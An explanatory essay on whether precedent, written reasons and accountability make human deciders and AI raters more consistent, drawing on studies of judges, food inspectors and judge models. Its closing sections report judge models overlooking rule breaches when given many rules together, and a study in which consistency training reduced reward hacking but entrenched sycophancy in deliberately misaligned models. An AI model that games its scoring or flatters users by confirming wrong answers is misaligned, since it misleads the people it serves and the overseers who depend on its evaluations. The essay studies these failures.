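Deciders can also avoid following a precedent they dislike by citing a new factor. Hal's case settled 8 of the 32 possible combinations. If counsellors accept one more reason for silence, such as the client being under 18, the number of combinations doubles to 64, but Hal's case still settles only 8. Someone has to decide whether the client's age is a good reason for silence or an excuse to avoid the precedent.

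Precedent can still help despite these limits. Counsellors who disagree about Max can still agree about Ines, because the argument for disclosure is plainly stronger in her case than in Hal's. For harder comparisons, a developer could ask people to agree on the relevant factors and which side each one favours before deciding any cases. The counsellors would then have to discuss whether drunk driving and a planned attack count as the same kind of risk. If they couldn't agree, the developer could record that disagreement instead of leaving a model to infer it from conflicting decisions.

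## Requiring deciders to give reasons

Courts, hospitals and companies often ask people to explain their decisions. Having to write down reasons could make people decide more consistently. The reasons could also help a model learn the rule behind the decisions, or show that people who reached the same verdict disagree about values. One of these benefits can appear without the others. For example, someone who decides first and writes a justification afterwards adds a reason to the dataset but doesn't decide any more consistently.

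### Judges who write before they decide

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) tested whether serving judges in China are less biased if they write their reasons before deciding. An earlier version, in the dissertation *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016), gives the details. In one case, three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them and hit the motorcycle, and one of the men later died. The 145 judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or committed manslaughter. About half of them also read that the woman was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day. The bribery had no bearing on self-defence, and another court would try it.

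Some judges decided immediately, some wrote reasons first, and others had to wait a minute before deciding. The table gives their average sentences in years.

| | Not told of the bribe | Told of the bribe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided immediately | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Waited a minute | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons cut the effect of the bribe by about three-quarters, but waiting a minute did the same, so the benefit may come from thinking for longer. The groups were small, and the reduction was only marginally significant. In a second case, about a theft, some judges learned that the thief had a recent conviction, which by law should lengthen the sentence. The conviction added about a year to the sentence under all three procedures. Writing therefore seems to weaken irrelevant influences more than relevant ones.

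However, the judges who wrote reasons first still disagreed with one another. Of those who didn't know about the bribe, 60% convicted the woman. Two of these judges drawn at random would agree only 52% of the time, the same rate as for the surgeons who split 60/40, and the lowest possible rate is 50%. Liu's result concerns bias from one irrelevant fact and provides little evidence about noise between judges who read the same file.

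Writing reasons before deciding can also change the decision. In another of Liu's experiments, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit someone, who then spent 56 days in hospital. The law required full compensation, which was more than the man could easily afford. Among judges who gave a verdict before their reasons, 32% ordered full compensation, compared with 65% of those who wrote their reasons first. Two random judges would agree 57% of the time in the first group and 54% in the second, so writing first moved judges from mercy towards the letter of the law without making them agree more often. A developer who requires reasons in order to reduce noise could instead change how deciders make the tradeoff and leave just as much noise.

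The reasons themselves may not have caused the shift. Liu found a similar effect when judges had to define a difficult legal term that was irrelevant to the case, so a formal frame of mind may be enough to cause it. Something similar seems to happen outside courts, where thinking about reasons makes people more sensitive to moral norms, according to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*.

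The 2018 article also warns about letting someone else write the reasons. Having law clerks draft their opinions reinforced judges' biases.

### Having to answer to someone

Giving reasons may have different effects when deciders have to defend them to other people. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on this question in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and if the audience is well informed, has unknown views, and cares about accuracy and about how people reach their decisions. People who know the audience's views tend to adopt them, and people who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it.

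Raters who work for an AI developer can often guess what the developer wants. If they have to explain their decisions to its staff, their answers may become more alike because they are all writing for the same audience. Those answers would then reflect the developer's influence on the raters, which is a problem if the developer wants to learn the public's values.

Accountability can also make predictions worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that people who expected to justify their predictions were more easily swayed by uninformative details. For example, someone predicting a student's grades from hours of study might make a less extreme prediction after reading that the student is cheerful and owns a bicycle, as if these details weakened the useful evidence. A bail judge who has to explain a decision could similarly give some weight to everything in the file, relevant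 or not.

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, distinguish between holding people accountable for how they decide and for how their decisions turn out. When a value tradeoff has no checkable outcome, people can only be held accountable for how they decide. Tetlock and Mellers report the worry that this kind of accountability can become a ritual, with people putting their effort into looking rigorous.

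They also explain how accountability can change the balance between two kinds of error. Suppose three analysts are equally good at spotting countries that are secretly building nuclear weapons. The one who most fears missing a real case will raise the most false alarms. Similarly, a moderator who has to justify leaving a post up, but not removing one, has a reason to remove more. Requiring reasons for both decisions would avoid this incentive.

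### Food inspectors who compared notes

The best evidence on consistency comes from a trial in which deciders discussed their reasons with colleagues. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, randomly assigned half of the food safety inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle, to peer review. These inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants and other food businesses with a randomly chosen colleague. Each pair scored violations separately and then discussed their differences.

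The inspectors disagreed in 60% of these joint inspections. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) adds that inspectors cited major violations differently even when they saw the same conditions and agreed about the risks. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to apply the health code.

Ho then compared the two groups using more than 28,000 inspections that staff carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations inspectors recorded by 17% to 19% and appeared to make them more consistent. The county adopted peer review as standard practice, although Ho and Elias write that substantial differences between inspectors remained.

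The county also used the disagreements to write guidance on difficult items and to train staff at weekly sessions, so the trial doesn't show how much the discussions achieved on their own. Structure alone may not be enough, since *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (Ho, Sherman and Wyman, 2018) found no detectable effect when the same county put half of its inspection items on a checklist.

In a separate account of the trial, Ho explains that the increase in violations came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite them. Peer review therefore reduced level noise by making lenient inspectors stricter. Making strict inspectors more lenient would also have reduced it, but would have struck a different balance between public safety and the burden on restaurants. A model trained on the later inspections would learn the stricter balance.

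A different kind of accountability instead made inspectors less strict. After the county began requiring restaurants to display ratings based on their inspections, inspectors recorded fewer critical violations. Independent observers found no matching improvement in how restaurants handled food. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings made inspectors more reluctant to cite violations.

### Reasons that people invent or leave out

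Explaining a choice can make it worse. In 1991, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated them. Liu argues that such findings matter little for courts, because legal decisions, unlike tastes, are analytical. Rating a chatbot's answers involves both analysis and taste. A rater who has to explain why one message of condolence is better than another may write about length because warmth is harder to describe, and may then choose based on length.

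People can also give sincere reasons for a decision they never made. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people for their views on moral questions, then secretly reversed two of the statements on the form. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of the reversals, an effect researchers call choice blindness. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

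Judges' reasons can leave out what influenced the verdict. Liu describes an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which judges were more likely to convict a defendant who was unsympathetic towards the victim. The defendant's attitude was legally irrelevant, and none of the judges mentioned it in their reasons. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges may use various legal techniques to justify biased decisions.

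Written reasons can also omit influences that aren't improper. Judges in China may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most say that precedent plays little or no role. But when Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) observed Chinese judges deciding a realistic case, the judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes. Precedent seemed to influence their decisions significantly, yet they rarely mentioned it. A model trained on their written reasons would learn to explain decisions by statute even when a precedent had changed the outcome.

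### Reasons as training data

A model can learn from far fewer examples when deciders give honest reasons. Suppose a moderator removes posts because of one feature out of 16 that a model could consider, and each feature independently appears in half of all posts. If the moderator truthfully states the reason, the model can identify the feature from a single decision. Without reasons, each decision rules out, on average, half of the remaining wrong features. Of the 15 wrong features, an average of about one (15/2⁴) is still possible after four decisions, and about 0.015 (15/2¹⁰) after ten.

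If a moderator cites a respectable feature of a post but removes it because of another, a model trained on the stated reasons will learn the wrong rule. Developers should keep both the reasons and the decisions so they can check for this, because the moderator will leave up some posts that have the stated feature.

Experiments with written explanations have found moderate gains. In 2024, Zachary Ankner and colleagues trained reward models to write a critique of each answer before scoring it. On RewardBench, a standard test of how often a model prefers the better of two answers, these models beat ordinary reward models by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. The same year, Hoang Anh Just and colleagues added explanations to existing comparisons and found that models could learn from less data.

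Language models wrote the explanations in both projects, so the gains don't show how useful people's own reasons are. A language model that sees only which answer a rater chose has to infer why, and it can produce a sensible reason for a choice the rater made out of fatigue. This resembles the delegated writing that reinforced bias among Liu's judges. Better scores don't prove that the explanations are true either. Writing a critique gives a model more computation before it produces a score, which could help even if no rater thought about the points in the critique.

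Some evidence supports asking people to say more than which answer they prefer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites research in which reward models trained on a combination of ratings, comparisons and descriptive evaluations did better than models trained on only one type of feedback.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Raters, like the counsellors in Hal's case, can agree on a verdict for different reasons. Suppose two raters both say a chatbot should not explain how to fast for five days, one because the user sounds like a teenager and the other because they believe chatbots should never give medical advice. If the user says they are 40, perhaps only the second rater would still object.

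In a 2023 study by Shanshan Xu and colleagues, two specialists in human rights law read cases from the European Court of Human Rights and marked the facts they considered relevant to the outcome. Their agreement was weak. The researchers traced most of the differences to legal context that the task had left unclear. The two lawyers may have been thinking about different legal questions, so people who give different reasons do not necessarily hold different values.

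Reasons can help separate errors from differences in values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* defines an annotation error as a label that someone assigned for an invalid reason, such as misunderstanding the instructions. Suppose a rater rejects an answer that gives the correct dose of a drug. If the rater believed the dose was wrong, the developer can correct the mistake. But if the rater believes adults should not receive such information from a chatbot, correcting facts will not settle the disagreement.

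Because people can invent reasons, a developer also needs to test them. The simplest way is to change the fact the rater cited and ask again, preferably later and among other cases. If a rater who cited the user's young age still wants a refusal when the user is 40, age was probably not the real reason, or at least not the only one. The test requires extra ratings, but unlike the written reason alone, it provides evidence about what the rater would decide if the cited fact were different.

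### Models that apply many rules at once

Developers now often use language models, called judge models, to check whether an AI system's answers follow written rules. A natural way to make a judge model explain its overall verdict is to ask it for a decision on each rule as well. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether the overall verdicts were consistent with the decisions on each rule.

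They gave six models 500 conversations and a simplified set of 57 rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each model judged every conversation against the whole set, then against each rule in a separate request. If an answer breaks any one rule, it breaks the set, so the overall verdict should be

verdict on the whole set = most serious verdict on any single rule

where "violation" counts as more serious than "unsure", and "unsure" as more serious than "no violation". Liao and colleagues call a case inconsistent if this equation fails.

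In one case, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and a chatbot said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but flagged none when it was given all the rules together.

The models were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and in 40% to 80% with all 57. They were almost always more lenient about a rule when they saw it among the others. Many of the largest changes involved style, such as being warm, but the models also became more lenient about rules that OpenAI treats as most important, including one about acting only within an agreed scope.

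When Liao and colleagues made six models decide on every rule before giving an overall verdict, inconsistency fell for three models and rose for two. A model's decisions on the individual rules almost always fitted its overall verdict, but they often contradicted the same model's decisions when it was given each rule alone. For models, as for people, giving reasons that fit a verdict doesn't show that the decider would apply those reasons in another setting.

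Training the model helped more. Liao and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a case and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A verdict on the whole set of rules scored well if it matched the result implied by the original model's separate decisions on each rule. On new conversations, the inconsistency of Google's Gemma-4-31B fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its decisions on individual rules.

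Rewriting the rules also helped, without any training. Liao and colleagues had Gemma revise the rules to remove ambiguity, and the two best versions added exemptions and an order of priority. One version made 17.8% of cases newly consistent and the other 21.4%, while 4.0% became newly inconsistent. The revised rules settle tradeoffs that the originals left open, so people should check them, as Liao and colleagues recommend.

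### Whether consistency makes a verdict right

Training Gemma to follow its separate decisions assumed that those decisions were a good standard, which is doubtful when there are many rules. Suppose a model wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time for each rule, and its errors are independent. For an answer that breaks no rules, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98² = 4%

with two rules, and

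1 − 0.98⁵⁷ = 68%

with 57. Some of the growth in inconsistency could come from false alarms like these. Training the overall verdict to match them would make the model more coherent and less accurate.

A rule can also mean something different when read with the other rules. A short reply may seem to break a rule about warmth when a model is given only that rule, but may be reasonable if another rule calls for concise answers. Courts similarly read a statute as a whole. In the melatonin case, though, nothing obvious in the other rules excuses advice about a child's medicine, so the lenient verdict looks like an oversight.

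Liao and colleagues acknowledge that training the separate decisions to match the overall verdict would be equally valid. Both directions could produce the same consistency score, but one would make the model stricter and the other more lenient. A model that never reported any violation would be perfectly consistent. (The trained Gemma did not do this, and continued to use all three verdicts.)

Training for consistency can strengthen bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on 108 models that researchers had trained to misbehave. These methods train a model to answer consistently, for example across different wordings of a question, usually without giving it the right answer. They generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, but tended to increase sycophancy, measured as confirming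 a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes bad behaviour that changes easily with the wording or the sample, and reinforces bad behaviour that is stable. Selecting human deciders by how well their verdicts fit their reasons would carry a similar risk, because a judge who always treats poverty as a sign that someone is dangerous, and always says so, would pass.
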